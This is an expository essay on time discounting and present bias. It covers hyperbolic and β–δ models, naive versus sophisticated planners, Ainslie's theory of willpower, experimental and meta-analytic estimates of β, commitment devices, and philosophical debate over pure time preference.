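This cannot happen to an exponential discounter. When Saturday's treat is d days away, she compares 50 × δ^d with 80 × δ^(d+1). Dividing both by δ^d leaves 50 and 80 × δ, so her choice doesn't depend on d. However far away Saturday is, she prefers to wait for the 80 if δ is above 0.625 and prefers the 50 if δ is below it. If she is impatient enough to take the 50 on Saturday, she was already planning to take it on Monday. The table shows the value of the 50 and then of the 80 under each formula.

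| Days until the first treat | Exponential (δ = 0.8) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | β–δ (β = ½, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4 and 21.0 | 8.3 and 11.4 | 25 and 40 |
| 1 | 40 and 51.2 | 25 and 26.7 | 25 and 40 |
| 0 | 50 and 64 | 50 and 40 | 50 and 40 |

Exponential discounting also has trouble explaining ordinary short-term impatience. If someone discounts exponentially and cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow, a year from now counts 0.99^365 = 0.026 times as much as today. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that nobody cares forty times as much about now as about next year. They conclude that any noticeable impatience over a day or a week is evidence of present bias. This is persuasive if discounting is the only reason for the impatience, but people may also prefer the earlier reward because the later one is less certain.

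The hyperbolic and β–δ formulas make different predictions when both rewards are delayed. Ainslie reports that people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three often stopped preferring the $50 when both payments were delayed another three years. A hyperbolic discounter with k above 1 per year would choose this way. A β–δ discounter would not, because all four payments are delayed and β shrinks them by the same proportion. O'Donoghue and Rabin think β–δ captures the psychology better. They note that when experimenters put a short delay before every payment and find little departure from exponential discounting, the results favour β–δ over the hyperbola. Much of this evidence comes from choices about money, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

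### When is a reversal inconsistent?

In the mid-1950s, Robert Strotz concluded that a person's preferences will be inconsistent over time if her discount function is anything other than exponential. As the algebra above shows, a one-day gap matters equally at every distance only if each extra day shrinks value by the same proportion, which is what exponential discounting means. Strotz did not propose a particular alternative to exponential discounting, but he saw that someone who expects her preferences to change like this has a reason to bind herself in advance.

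His conclusion assumes that discounting depends only on the delay, counted afresh from whatever day it happens to be. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, isolated this assumption by defining three properties that economists had tended to run together:

- Stationarity: at any one moment, moving both rewards earlier or later by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. If on Monday she prefers 80 on Sunday to 50 on Saturday, then on Monday she also prefers 80 tomorrow to 50 today.
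- Time invariance: her ranking depends on how far away the rewards are, and not on the calendar. If on Monday she prefers 80 in six days to 50 in five, she has the same preference on Saturday about rewards five and six days after that.
- Time consistency: her ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as the dates approach. If on Monday she prefers 80 on Sunday to 50 on Saturday, she still does on Saturday.

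Halevy proved that any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. Suppose someone's preferences are time consistent and time invariant, and on Monday she prefers 80 on Sunday to 50 on Saturday. By time consistency, she still prefers the 80 when Saturday comes and the choice is between 80 the next day and 50 at once. By time invariance, she also prefers 80 on Tuesday to 50 at once when asked on Monday. So on Monday she ranks the near pair and the distant pair the same way, as stationarity requires. The other two proofs use the same steps in a different order.

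In the usual experiment, people choose on a single day between two near rewards and between two distant ones. Someone who prefers 50 today to 80 tomorrow, but 80 in six days to 50 in five, breaks stationarity. To infer that she will abandon her plan to wait for the 80, we must also assume that her preferences are time invariant, and they may not be. On Monday she might take the 50 because she has just met the experimenter and does not trust him to come back. If he turns up on Saturday with the money, she may trust him enough to wait until Sunday, as she said she would.

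Stationarity is not obviously something to aim for, either. Someone whose sister is visiting on the tenth may prefer one bottle of wine that day to two the day after, although she would rather have two bottles tomorrow than one today. This violates stationarity, even though she never changes her mind about the tenth. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

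The opposite case is just as much of a problem for the usual experiment. A student with money in the bank says on Monday that she would wait a day for the larger sum, whether she is offered the choice now or next month. When next month comes, her rent is due and she takes the smaller sum immediately. Her answers on Monday were stationary, but she still departed from her plan.

Halevy tested how often people have one of these properties without the others. Students in economics tutorials said how much extra they would need to wait a week for $100, first when the $100 was available at once and then when it was four weeks off. Four weeks later they answered again about the payment that had now come due. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 51 violated stationarity, but 15 of those kept their original ranking four weeks later. Fewer than half of the 51 had deviated in the direction of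 present bias. Of the 66 whose answers were stationary, 25 changed their ranking four weeks later. Overall, 48% were time consistent, or 60% if near misses count. So a reversal seen on one day is poor evidence of what a particular person will do later, at least with payments of money.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

When a person's preferences change as dates approach, economists call her sophisticated if she predicts the change correctly and naive if she expects her preferences to stay the same. O'Donoghue and Rabin used an example about the cinema to show how much this difference matters.

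Someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, and whichever Saturday she picks, she will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of missing them is 3, then 5, then 8, then 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it drops out of the comparison. She has β = ½ and δ = 1, which means that any cost in the future counts for half and there is no other discounting. (The value of ½ makes the arithmetic easy, and is not an estimate of anyone's actual bias.)

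An agent without present bias, whose β is 1, writes the report on the first Saturday because the film she misses that day, worth 3, is the least valuable.

The naive agent compares a cost of 3 now with a cost of 5 next week, which she discounts to 2.5, so she waits, intending to write the report next Saturday. When that Saturday comes, the 5 counts in full and the following week's 8 counts as 4, so she waits again. On the third Saturday she compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits once more. On the fourth she has to write the report and miss the best film of the month, which she never planned to do.

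The sophisticated agent works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would compare 8 with 6.5 and put the report off, as the naive agent does. If she waits on the second Saturday, she will therefore write the report on the fourth, a loss that counts for 6.5. Writing it on the second would lose her only 5, so she would do it then. On the first Saturday, she knows she will write it the following week if she waits. That loss counts for 2.5, compared with 3 for writing it now, so she goes to the first film and writes the report on the second Saturday. She favours the present as much as the naive agent does, but she puts the report off for one week instead of three.

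Self-knowledge can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose she has no report to write, and instead has a coupon for one of the four films, now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. An agent without present bias waits for the last film. The naive agent also plans to wait for it, and passes up the first two because the last film counts for 6.5 while it is still in the future. On the third Saturday, that day's film is worth 8, so she goes. The sophisticated agent foresees this. On the second Saturday she would be choosing between 5 now and the third film, which counts for 4, so she would go. She therefore knows on the first Saturday that she would not wait past the second, so she compares 3 now with the second film, which counts for 2.5, and goes to the worst film of the four.

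Sophistication can also make people do things too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has a weekend to write a paper, and Saturday is the best day to write it, judged without present bias. If she is sophisticated, she writes it on Friday night because she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, which would be worse still. To an observer, she would seem unusually patient.

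The coupon example shows why a sophisticated agent wants a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises a future option. On the first Saturday she values the last film at 6.5 and the film she will actually see at 3, so she would give up as much as 3.5 to have the coupon stamped "valid on the fourth Saturday only". The naive agent would give up nothing, because she expects to wait for the last film anyway. For the report, the sophisticated agent needs no commitment device on the first Saturday, since her later self will do what she now wants. But a week earlier, when all four Saturdays lay in the future, she would have preferred to do the report on the first Saturday and would have given up a little to be held to it.

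Some animals seem to seek commitment too. Ainslie found in 1974 that pigeons would peck a key whose only effect was to spare them a later choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. The evidence in people is harder to interpret. Alfred Marshall had noticed that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small amounts, although buying in bulk was cheaper. They may have done so to limit what they would use, but O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a naive person might also buy small packets because each time she predicts that she will not want much. They think most people are partly aware of their future weakness and partly naive about it. For example, a smoker may pay for a clinic and also keep telling herself that she will stop tomorrow.

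### Bargaining with later selves

People can also resist a temptation that is still available, which commitment devices do not explain. In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie distinguishes two ways of doing this, suppression and resolve. Suppression means keeping one's attention off the temptation or refusing to reconsider it. It takes effort and tends to fail if it has to go on for long. He regards Holton's account of resolutions as a refined version of suppression. Resolve means considering the temptation directly and still finding it better to refuse, because more than the treat itself depends on the choice.

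Suppose the woman who discounts hyperbolically faces her choice on five successive days. Each day she can have 50 at once or 80 the day after. If she takes each day as it comes, she will choose the 50 every time. If she settles all five choices together on the first day, the sums are:

- 50 every time: 50 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕) = 114.2
- 80 every time: 80 × (½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + ⅙) = 116.0

Waiting has the higher total value, although her discounting has not changed. She loses 10 by waiting on the first day, the difference between 50 and 40. The other four choices are far enough away for her to prefer the larger reward, and valued from the first day, they gain her 1.7, 3.3, 3.5 and 3.3, a total of 11.8. With only four choices in all, the three later gains would come to 8.5, and waiting would be worth 102.7 against 104.2 for not waiting. Ainslie calls this effect bundling. It makes no difference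 to an exponential discounter, who already ranks every pair the same way.

The β–δ formula can produce bundling too. With β = ½ and δ = 1, bundling two choices is enough to favour waiting, which loses 10 on the first and gains 15 on the second. Ainslie replies that this works so well only because the chosen δ makes the person patient about everything except the present. He thinks we are born with steep discount curves and have to learn that kind of patience, so a theory of willpower should explain that patience rather than assume it.

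Bundling works only if something stops the woman from making an exception for today. Her best plan is to take the 50 now and wait on the other four days, which is worth 50 + 76 = 126. A plan to lapse now and behave well afterwards will always beat a plan to behave well throughout.

Ainslie answers that she does not believe it, because she cannot bind tomorrow's self and her best evidence about what she will do tomorrow is what she does today. If she takes the 50 now, she has to expect that she will take it tomorrow, when the situation will look the same. Today's choice becomes a test case, in which she risks losing confidence in the whole series of larger rewards. Ainslie compares her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who are each tempted to defect but have reason to cooperate as long as they can expect the others to. The resulting rules are open to negotiation.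 A smoker may allow herself a cigarette on her birthday, because birthdays are rare and easy to recognise, but an exception for hard days would soon apply to most of the week.

In a thought experiment by the psychologist John Monterosso, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette in her hand. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either. Refusing it seems worthwhile only while she is unsure whether she will keep smoking.

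Whether a lapse is worth avoiding depends on the length of the series. In the series of five, waiting loses her 10 today and the later choices are worth 11.8, so a lapse would have to lower her chance of waiting on each of the other days by about 85 percentage points before it was worth avoiding. In a series of ten, about 40 points would be enough. A fixed end is also a problem, because if the woman waits on the first day, she has only four choices left on the second, and by the same sums she now prefers the 50 every time. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and might not wait on the first day either. Ainslie's mechanism therefore suits smoking, drinking and dieting, where no last occasion is in sight, much better than a week of revision before an exam.

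Michael Bratman objected that this is not a real prisoner's dilemma, since a person can't retaliate against her past self. Ainslie accepts that she has no wish to retaliate, but argues that if she sees that she gave in yesterday, she has less reason to expect her later selves to cooperate, and so less reason to cooperate today. The result is the same as if she had retaliated. This seems right, but it makes the bargain depend on what she believes about herself, and a person who is good at finding excuses could lapse quite often without losing much confidence in her later selves.

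The direct evidence is modest. In experiments, both people and rats become more patient when they choose between bundles of rewards, but Ainslie concedes that the human results "have not been dramatic". He puts more weight on relapse. Dieters, smokers and alcoholics who give in once after a period of success often report suddenly losing confidence that they can resist the next time. In one experiment, people felt craving when they believed they had drunk alcohol, but not when they had drunk it unknowingly. This fits the idea that a lapse affects people through what they infer about themselves from it, though shame or disappointment could have a similar effect. A more direct test supported him less. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks a week apart, and showed little awareness that how much they did the first time predicted how much they would do the second time. Ainslie answers that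 nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably hadn't made resolutions.

### What the critics said

The economist and philosopher Don Ross was one of twenty-six commentators who replied to Ainslie's *Willpower with and without effort*. In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021), he thought that Ainslie had put too much weight on discounting as the problem willpower has to solve. In his view, animals rarely choose between rewards that differ only in when they arrive, and people mostly face uncertainty, which they learn to turn into calculable risks. The distrustful subject in Halevy's experiment illustrates how easily delay and risk are confused.

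Other critics accepted more of the theory but pointed to gaps in it. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, observed that it does not explain how people pick the right form of willpower for the situation. They have to notice that they are being tempted, choose between resolve and suppression, and check whether the choice is working. Some people are much better at this than others. The commentary *Willpower is overrated* questioned how much resisting achieves in daily life. In some studies people who tried to resist a temptation did reasonably well, but in another they succeeded less than half the time.

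In his reply to the commentaries, Ainslie noted that apparently nobody had disputed that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, although some thought that treating delay as risk, or a contest between "hot" and "cool" valuation systems, could equally produce the behaviour he predicted. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Ainslie had also reported that exponential curves fit the financial choices of about half of adult subjects better than hyperbolic ones do. He believes that these people started out as hyperbolic discounters and learned to compensate. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both patient and impatient adults then count as evidence for it.

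### Akrasia without a change of ranking

Discounting explains one large class of failures well. Tenenbaum's lawyer, who told his client's story at a party and regretted it at once, may have changed his mind and then changed it back without learning anything. Hyperbolic discounting explains why he might do this, though it does not make it rational. The laughter was seconds away and the damage to his career was months away, so for a short time he valued telling the story more than keeping quiet. He regretted it once the laughter was over because only the damage was still to come.

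We cannot tell from the formulas whether the lawyer was akratic. They give each option one number at each moment, and that number could represent either how good he judged the option to be or how much he wanted it. If his judgement changed, he did what he then thought best, and his fault was inconsistency over time. If only his desire changed, he acted against a judgement he still held. Discounting would then supply the cause that Mele proposed, which is that a nearby reward moves us more than we think it is worth. But we would need something besides the discount formula to represent his judgement.

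Sam is a case of this kind. Ainslie defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's own usual standards. Sam's judgement has not shifted even temporarily, so there is no reversal for discounting to explain. A hyperbolic curve could describe the pull of the wine, but it would not explain why his settled view about the morning has so little influence on what he does.

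Some akratic acts do not involve choosing a nearer reward. A woman at a dinner thinks she ought to object to a cruel joke, but laughs along with everyone else. She avoids awkwardness and gives up self-respect in the same few seconds. A man judges that he should leave work now for his daughter's birthday tea, but stays to polish a report that isn't due until next month. Discounting alone would have led him to leave, because the tea comes sooner than the deadline.

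## How strong is present bias when it is measured?

The example of the filmgoer who kept putting off her report used a β of ½ to keep the arithmetic simple. Economists have tried for some forty years to measure people's actual β, mostly by offering them money. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) searched for empirical papers on discounting and found 222, more than 60% of which used some version of the same task.

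### Money now or money later

In this task, a participant chooses between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The choices often come in a list. For example, each row might offer her $100 today or a sum in a month that starts at $100 and rises by $2 a row. Almost everyone takes today's $100 in the first row. If she first chooses to wait when the later sum reaches $110, the experimenter concludes that $110 in a month is worth about as much to her as $100 now.

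This alone doesn't show present bias, because an impatient exponential discounter could answer the same way. The experimenter therefore gives her a second list with both payments moved back by, say, six months. Economists call this a front-end delay. Suppose she waits the extra month once the later sum reaches $104. By the β–δ formula, the second list gives a monthly δ of 100/104 = 0.96, and the first gives β × δ = 100/110 = 0.91. Dividing 0.91 by 0.96 gives a β of about 0.95.

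The calculation assumes that she gets the benefit of a payment on the day it arrives. But O'Donoghue and Rabin pointed out that someone who can borrow and save freely should use the market interest rate to choose between payments, in which case we can't infer her impatience from her answers. Cohen and colleagues add that only people who couldn't borrow, or who never thought ahead, would spend every payment as soon as they got it. A student whose rent is due has a good reason to take the $100 today, even if she feels the same about waiting for a pleasure as a student with savings.

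Trust and convenience also affect measured present bias, as Cheung (2024) explains in *Time Preference*. If today's $100 is cash in hand and next month's is a cheque that may never arrive, a perfectly patient person might take the cash. The problem is worst when only the immediate payment is safe and easy to collect, because its extra appeal then looks exactly like present bias. Careful experimenters try to make both payments equally certain and easy to claim.

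The two options also differ in size as well as date, which further complicates the measurement. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow because she does not care much about a second apple, even if she does not mind waiting. An experimenter who assumes that two apples are worth twice as much to her as one will think her more impatient than she is.

Given these problems, people's answers unsurprisingly predict little about their behaviour elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5% of the differences between people in behaviour that trades off the present against the future. Still, the answers seem to contain some information. Cheung describes a 2017 study by Pinger, in which people rated the statement "I live for today and do not think about tomorrow". Their ratings predicted their choices when the sooner payment was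 immediate but not when it was delayed, as one would expect if present bias is separate from general impatience.

### Dividing a budget between two dates

In 2012 James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the convex time budget, which lets people split their money between a sooner date and a later one. Suppose a participant has 100 tokens, each worth $1 on the sooner date or $1.20 on the later one. She will put every token on one date if an extra dollar is worth the same to her however many she already has, but will usually divide them if each extra dollar matters less than the last. The experimenter can change the value of the later tokens, see how she divides them, and estimate how quickly extra money loses its value for her, to avoid mistaking this for impatience.

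For example, suppose the utility of a payment is the square root of the amount, and she has a β of 0.8 and does not otherwise discount. When both dates are in the future, she prefers to put about 55 tokens on the later date. When the sooner date is today, she multiplies the later payment's utility by 0.8, so she puts only about 43 tokens there. The experimenter estimates β from this drop.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely, mainly according to whether the reward was money or something else. They also found a modest amount of selective reporting, in which researchers publish some results and leave out others, in the direction of exaggerating present bias. Correcting for it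 shrank the difference between money and other rewards. In the studies that used money, the estimates also depended on how long people had to wait for the supposedly immediate payment. This is a problem for the method, because people may not be tempted by money that won't arrive until the next day.

### Paying people in work

People can't save or borrow effort as they can money, so experiments that use work avoid the main problem with those that use money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, had students transcribe blurred Greek letters and complete partly finished games of Tetris over several weeks. The students first divided the tasks between two future dates a week apart. They could shift tasks from one date to the other at various rates, so avoiding one task on the first date could mean doing more or less than one on the second. When the first date came,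 they divided the tasks again. The experimenters then picked one of each student's decisions from the two rounds at random, and the student had to carry it out.

When the work was due that day, the students assigned themselves about 9% less of it than they had when planning ahead, which corresponds to a β of about 0.9. A companion experiment with money showed very little inconsistency, with a β of about 0.97.

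Something other than present bias could explain the change of plan. A student who always expects next week to be quieter than it turns out to be would also postpone her work. On the other hand, some people like to get unpleasant jobs over with, which would hide some of their present bias.

The random draw may also hide some present bias. Because only one decision will count, a student who assigns herself fewer tasks today gets only a small chance of an easier afternoon. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days before the workday with choices made when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. If other researchers find the same, the usual method has been understating present bias for effort.

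### The average estimates

Cheung, Tymula and Wang have pooled the literature on present bias twice. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021) gathered 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average β for money was 0.82, or 0.87 after correction for selective reporting. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025) used 86 studies and put the corrected figure for money at 0.94. It found no sign of selective reporting for other rewards. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

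| | Money, corrected for selective reporting | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.92) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.85) |
| 2025 version | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97) | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86) |

So the estimated bias for money, measured as the distance from a β of 1, has halved in four years. Newer studies probably explain part of this. In the 2021 draft, the estimates for money were already moving towards 1 over time, and several careful experiments had found no present bias for money. The 2025 average is still clearly below 1.

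Present bias is about four times as large for other rewards as for money, but the estimate for other rewards is much less certain. In the 2021 draft, it was an average of only 13 estimates, compared with 68 for money, and it combined things as different as food, health and effort. In the later version, which separates effort from the rest, present bias is stronger for effort than for money but weaker than for rewards people consume.

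The results behind these averages also vary widely. Of the money estimates in the 2021 draft, 57% showed significant present bias, 36% showed no significant bias, and 7% showed the opposite, with people giving the present too little weight. The bias was stronger among adults in general than among university students, who supply much of the data, and stronger in Europe than in North America. Whether the choices were real or hypothetical made no significant difference.

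### What these numbers mean for a choice

Over a week, we can ignore ordinary discounting and treat δ as 1. A woman with a β of 0.94 then values $100 next week at $94 today. If she can have $95 today instead, she takes it, although a month earlier she would have planned to wait for the $100. If the offer today is $90, she waits, as she would have planned. Her present bias changes what she does only when the immediate payment is between 94% and 100% of the later one.

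With a β of 0.75, the range is much wider. If she enjoys each scoop of ice cream equally, three scoops today are worth as much to her as four next week. A week in advance, she would plan to wait for the four, but when the day came, slightly more than three would be enough to change her mind.

Neither figure is low enough to produce the filmgoer's procrastination. To a naive person with a β of 0.75, missing a film worth 5 next week counts as a loss of 3.75. This is more than the 3 she would lose by missing today's film, so she writes the report on the first Saturday. If next week's film were worth 3.5, missing it would count as a loss of only 2.6, and she would put the report off. In general, she delays whenever waiting a week increases the loss by less than a third. If the loss grows slowly enough, she can go on delaying for months, always intending to start next week. A moderate present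 bias is enough to explain why people put off the dentist or a tax return for a long time, when each further week of delay does them very little harm.

### Asking the same people again

Most experiments question people only once, but Halevy found that answers given on one day poorly predict who will later change their mind. Many of the students who changed their ranking over four weeks had shown no present bias at the start. He concluded that his results challenge the view that present bias is the main source of inconsistent choices.

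Someone who discounts hyperbolically may plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one when it gets close, but she will not do the reverse. If hyperbolic discounting caused most reversals, impatient changes should therefore outnumber patient ones. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and asked them again as the sooner reward approached. Impatient and patient changes were equally common. This suggests that people more often changed their minds because they were unsure or their circumstances had changed than because they gave in to temptation.

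Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, studied the same problem in a field experiment in Nigeria. They asked whether hyperbolic discounting might explain why poor people save so little, and noted that a discount rate that changes over time could produce the same reversals. A farmer who is short of money may give present-biased answers before the harvest, yet do what he said he would once the harvest is in. The evidence for hyperbolic discounting is much stronger if the same person gives present-biased answers on one day and later abandons his plan.

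### The same curve without any waiting

People's answers may also depend on how they cope with the arithmetic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by keeping the arithmetic and removing the delay. In one part of their experiment, people valued payments such as $50 in twelve months. In the other, they valued an immediate payment of $50 shrunk twelve times, by 4% each time. The economists call the second kind of question an atemporal mirror.

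A mirror question has a correct answer. If $50 shrinks by 4% twelve times, it becomes 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, and if it shrinks 84 times, it becomes $1.62. The question involves no waiting, so impatience and temptation cannot affect the answer. Some participants received real money based on their choices, so a wrong valuation could cost them.

People valued payments too low when they had shrunk only a few times and too high when they had shrunk many times. If we treat each shrinking as a month's delay, their valuations follow a hyperbolic curve, falling steeply at first and then more gently. In the questions with real delays, people's implied annual impatience fell by between five and six percentage points for each additional year, compared with about five in the mirror questions. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ formula to the mirror answers, they got a β of 0.85. An economist who saw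 only that number would report a strong present bias, even though the mirror questions involved no delay and so present bias could not have affected the answers.

The likely reason is that people make a rough allowance for the shrinking instead of calculating it. A rough allowance tends to be too large for two steps and too small for eighty-four. If people treat delays in the same way, someone who discounts exponentially will appear to discount hyperbolically.

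Several findings suggest that people treat delays in the same way. Five hundred people answered both kinds of question, and those who undervalued a payment in the mirror tended to undervalue the matching delayed payment too. The correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, but it is about as high as the correlation when the same people answer the same delay questions several months apart. The hyperbolic pattern also became stronger when the experimenters made the amounts harder to work out, for example by writing $40 as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" and giving people 25 seconds to choose.

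Another test looked at people who were certain of a valuation and gave the same answer when asked again. Their impatience declined with longer delays only a tenth as steeply as other people's. Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90% of the decline. That figure is probably too high, because people who give confident and consistent answers may differ in other ways, such as having more experience with savings and loans. The mirrors are better evidence, because they rule out impatience by design.

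These results seriously weaken the case for inferring people's discounting from how they value money at increasing delays. Much of the evidence that people discount money hyperbolically relies on this inference. Whether these valuations reflect an error or a preference also matters for policy, since one would want to help people correct an error but might want to respect a preference.

Present bias holds up much better when it is measured with a front-end delay. When both payments move back by the same number of months, the gap between them doesn't change, so misjudging its length should affect both answers equally. People were a little more patient when neither payment was immediate, with implied annual impatience about three to four percentage points lower. People who were unsure of their answers did not show more of this effect than people who were sure, and in the mirrors the difference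 went the other way. So there seems to be some real present bias for money, but it is small, which fits the average β of 0.94.

Ainslie's subjects stopped preferring $50 to a later $100 when both payments were put off by three years. They also faced the same gap between payments each time, so misjudging its length does not easily explain their reversal. The same is true of the effort experiments, because the students divided their work between the same two dates both times. Enke and colleagues suggest that choices about consumption and effort may suffer from similar errors, since these choices are no easier to think through, but their experiments did not test this.

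### Do people want to be held to their plans?

Researchers can test for present bias without estimating a discount curve by measuring demand for commitment devices, but the test will miss people who are naive about their own bias.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, ran the best-known field experiment of this kind with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 existing and former clients a savings account that locked their money away until a date or a target sum they chose. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so a client with no self-control problem had little reason to want it, but 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients who received the offer than in a comparison group. The researchers had earlier asked the clients hypothetical questions about waiting for rewards,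 and women who seemed more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account. This supports the use of such questions, despite their faults. However, a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for loans, so some clients may have wanted it for that reason rather than to resist temptation.

Augenblick and colleagues also offered their student participants a commitment device, which made it more likely that they would have to carry out the division of work they had chosen in advance. When it was free, 59% chose it, and those who had shown more present bias about work were more likely to want it. But very few would pay even 25 cents for it, which suggests they didn't expect their later choices to harm them much.

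*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on whether people who accept a commitment device understand what they are choosing. The economists offered gym members a choice between an unconditional payment and the same payment only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times over the next four weeks. Many chose the conditional payment, which makes sense only for someone who wants to push herself to exercise, since otherwise she risks losing the money for nothing. The economists also offered the opposite contract, which paid only if the person went fewer than a certain number of times. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less.

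It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would give the same person both wishes about the same month. Many of these people probably misunderstood the offer, answered carelessly, or felt they ought to say yes. The contracts for more visits got people to exercise more, but accepting one had little to do with how present-biased someone was on other measures. When the economists gave people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Demand should have risen if present bias were the main reason for wanting them.

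In an influential 2002 experiment, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that proofreaders with evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters did better than those who chose their own deadlines or had only a final one. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the study and could not reproduce the result. Changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three original measures of performance, and evenly spaced deadlines were no better than the others at reducing procrastination.

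## Is it irrational to care less about the future?

Someone who can have one cookie now or two tomorrow takes the one, mainly because it comes sooner. Offered one cookie in seven days or two in eight, she would rather wait for the two. Greene uses this example in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* to show how people disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with her. A critic might object that she cares any less about tomorrow's pleasure than about today's, that she cares so much less that an extra cookie cannot make up for a day's wait, or that a day's delay matters more to her when it starts now than when it starts next week.

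These complaints do not all apply to the same people. Suppose her brother halves the value of a pleasure for every day he has to wait. He cares less than a hundredth as much about next week as about today (0.5⁷ = 0.008), and might spend his savings in a weekend. But he discounts exponentially, so he never abandons a plan merely because its date has come closer. The complaint about a changing rate therefore does not apply to him, though the others do. Greene gives the example of a hyperbolic discounter who sets the alarm for early exercise and then ignores it, while an equally lazy exponential discounter never sets it.

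Objecting only to steep discounting is hard to justify, because anyone who lets people value tomorrow's pleasure at 99% of today's needs a reason to forbid valuing it at 50%. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, suspects that much of the disapproval of hyperbolic discounters is left over from an older disapproval of steep discounting. He adds that people can also put off happiness for too long, and gives South Korea's long working week as a possible example. Greene replies that the early economists objected to all discounting, and chose steep examples only because the damage is easier to see. If he is right, all discounting is a fault, and steeper discounting is a worse one.

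### Treating all times alike

*Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed, 2018) gives three good reasons to prefer $100 now to $100 in a year: you could invest the money, you may be richer by then and need it less, and you may die or otherwise be unable to use it. None of these applies to a pleasure or pain that is certain to come and will feel just as intense when it does. Caring less about such an experience because it comes later is called pure time preference, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational.

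Temporal neutrality is the view that it is irrational to care less about something merely because it is in the future. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that one's feelings next year should matter as much as one's feelings in the next minute, if one could be equally sure of them. Frank Ramsey attributed discounting to a weakness of imagination. John Rawls held that when something happens is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it, although he allowed for uncertainty about the future and for changes in our capacity for enjoyment.

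Suppose a patient must have either one hour of pain today or two hours next month, and both are certain. If she chooses the two hours only because they come later, she will suffer twice as much by her own reckoning, and next month her reason for choosing them will seem worthless to her. The strength of the neutralist position is that she can see what she has lost even if she cares only about her own pain.

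Some philosophers think pure time preference is permissible. If you can go to the same opera this month or next month, you have to choose somehow, and it does not seem irrational to prefer this month for no further reason. Critics object that if two options are equally good, you have a reason to be indifferent between them. In *Pure Time Preference*, Lowry and Peterson (2016) reply that the equal values cancel out, like equal weights on kitchen scales, and so give you no reason to be indifferent.

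This reply works for ties, but the patient's options are not tied. Two hours of pain are worse than one, which is already a stronger reason to have the pain today. Someone who prefers the earlier opera, rather than just picking it, would presumably accept a slightly worse performance to get it, and then the argument from ties no longer applies because her options are not equally good.

An immortal who cares as much about the future as the present will never have a treat that keeps growing for as long as she leaves it, because she will always do better by waiting. Greene would allow a very slight bias towards the near future to avoid this, but only for people who live for ever.

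Many ordinary people already seem to be neutral about time. In *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, Miller, Norton and Latham describe a study that asked people when they would like to eat their favourite and most disliked meals. On average, people wanted good meals soon and bad ones later. But a large group had no preference, and another large group wanted the reverse, perhaps because they enjoy looking forward to a good meal and prefer to get a bad one over with.

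### Caring less about a self who is less like you

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason for discounting the future that does not depend on time itself mattering. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), he distinguished two views about what makes someone the same person over time. On the first, identity is a further fact beyond the person's body, memories, character and so on. On the second, reductionism, which Parfit accepted, identity consists in such facts. He argued that if reductionism is true, we cannot defend the traditional conception of prudence.

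Parfit developed the argument in 1984 by distinguishing two relations between a person now and the same person later. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief, or carrying out an intention. It comes in degrees, and there are usually fewer links over longer periods. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of seventy may have few direct links to herself at ten, but each day of her life was strongly connected to the next, so she is continuous with the girl. Parfit thought both relations give us reason to care about our future. Since connectedness weakens with time, he concluded that we can rationally care less about our more distant future.

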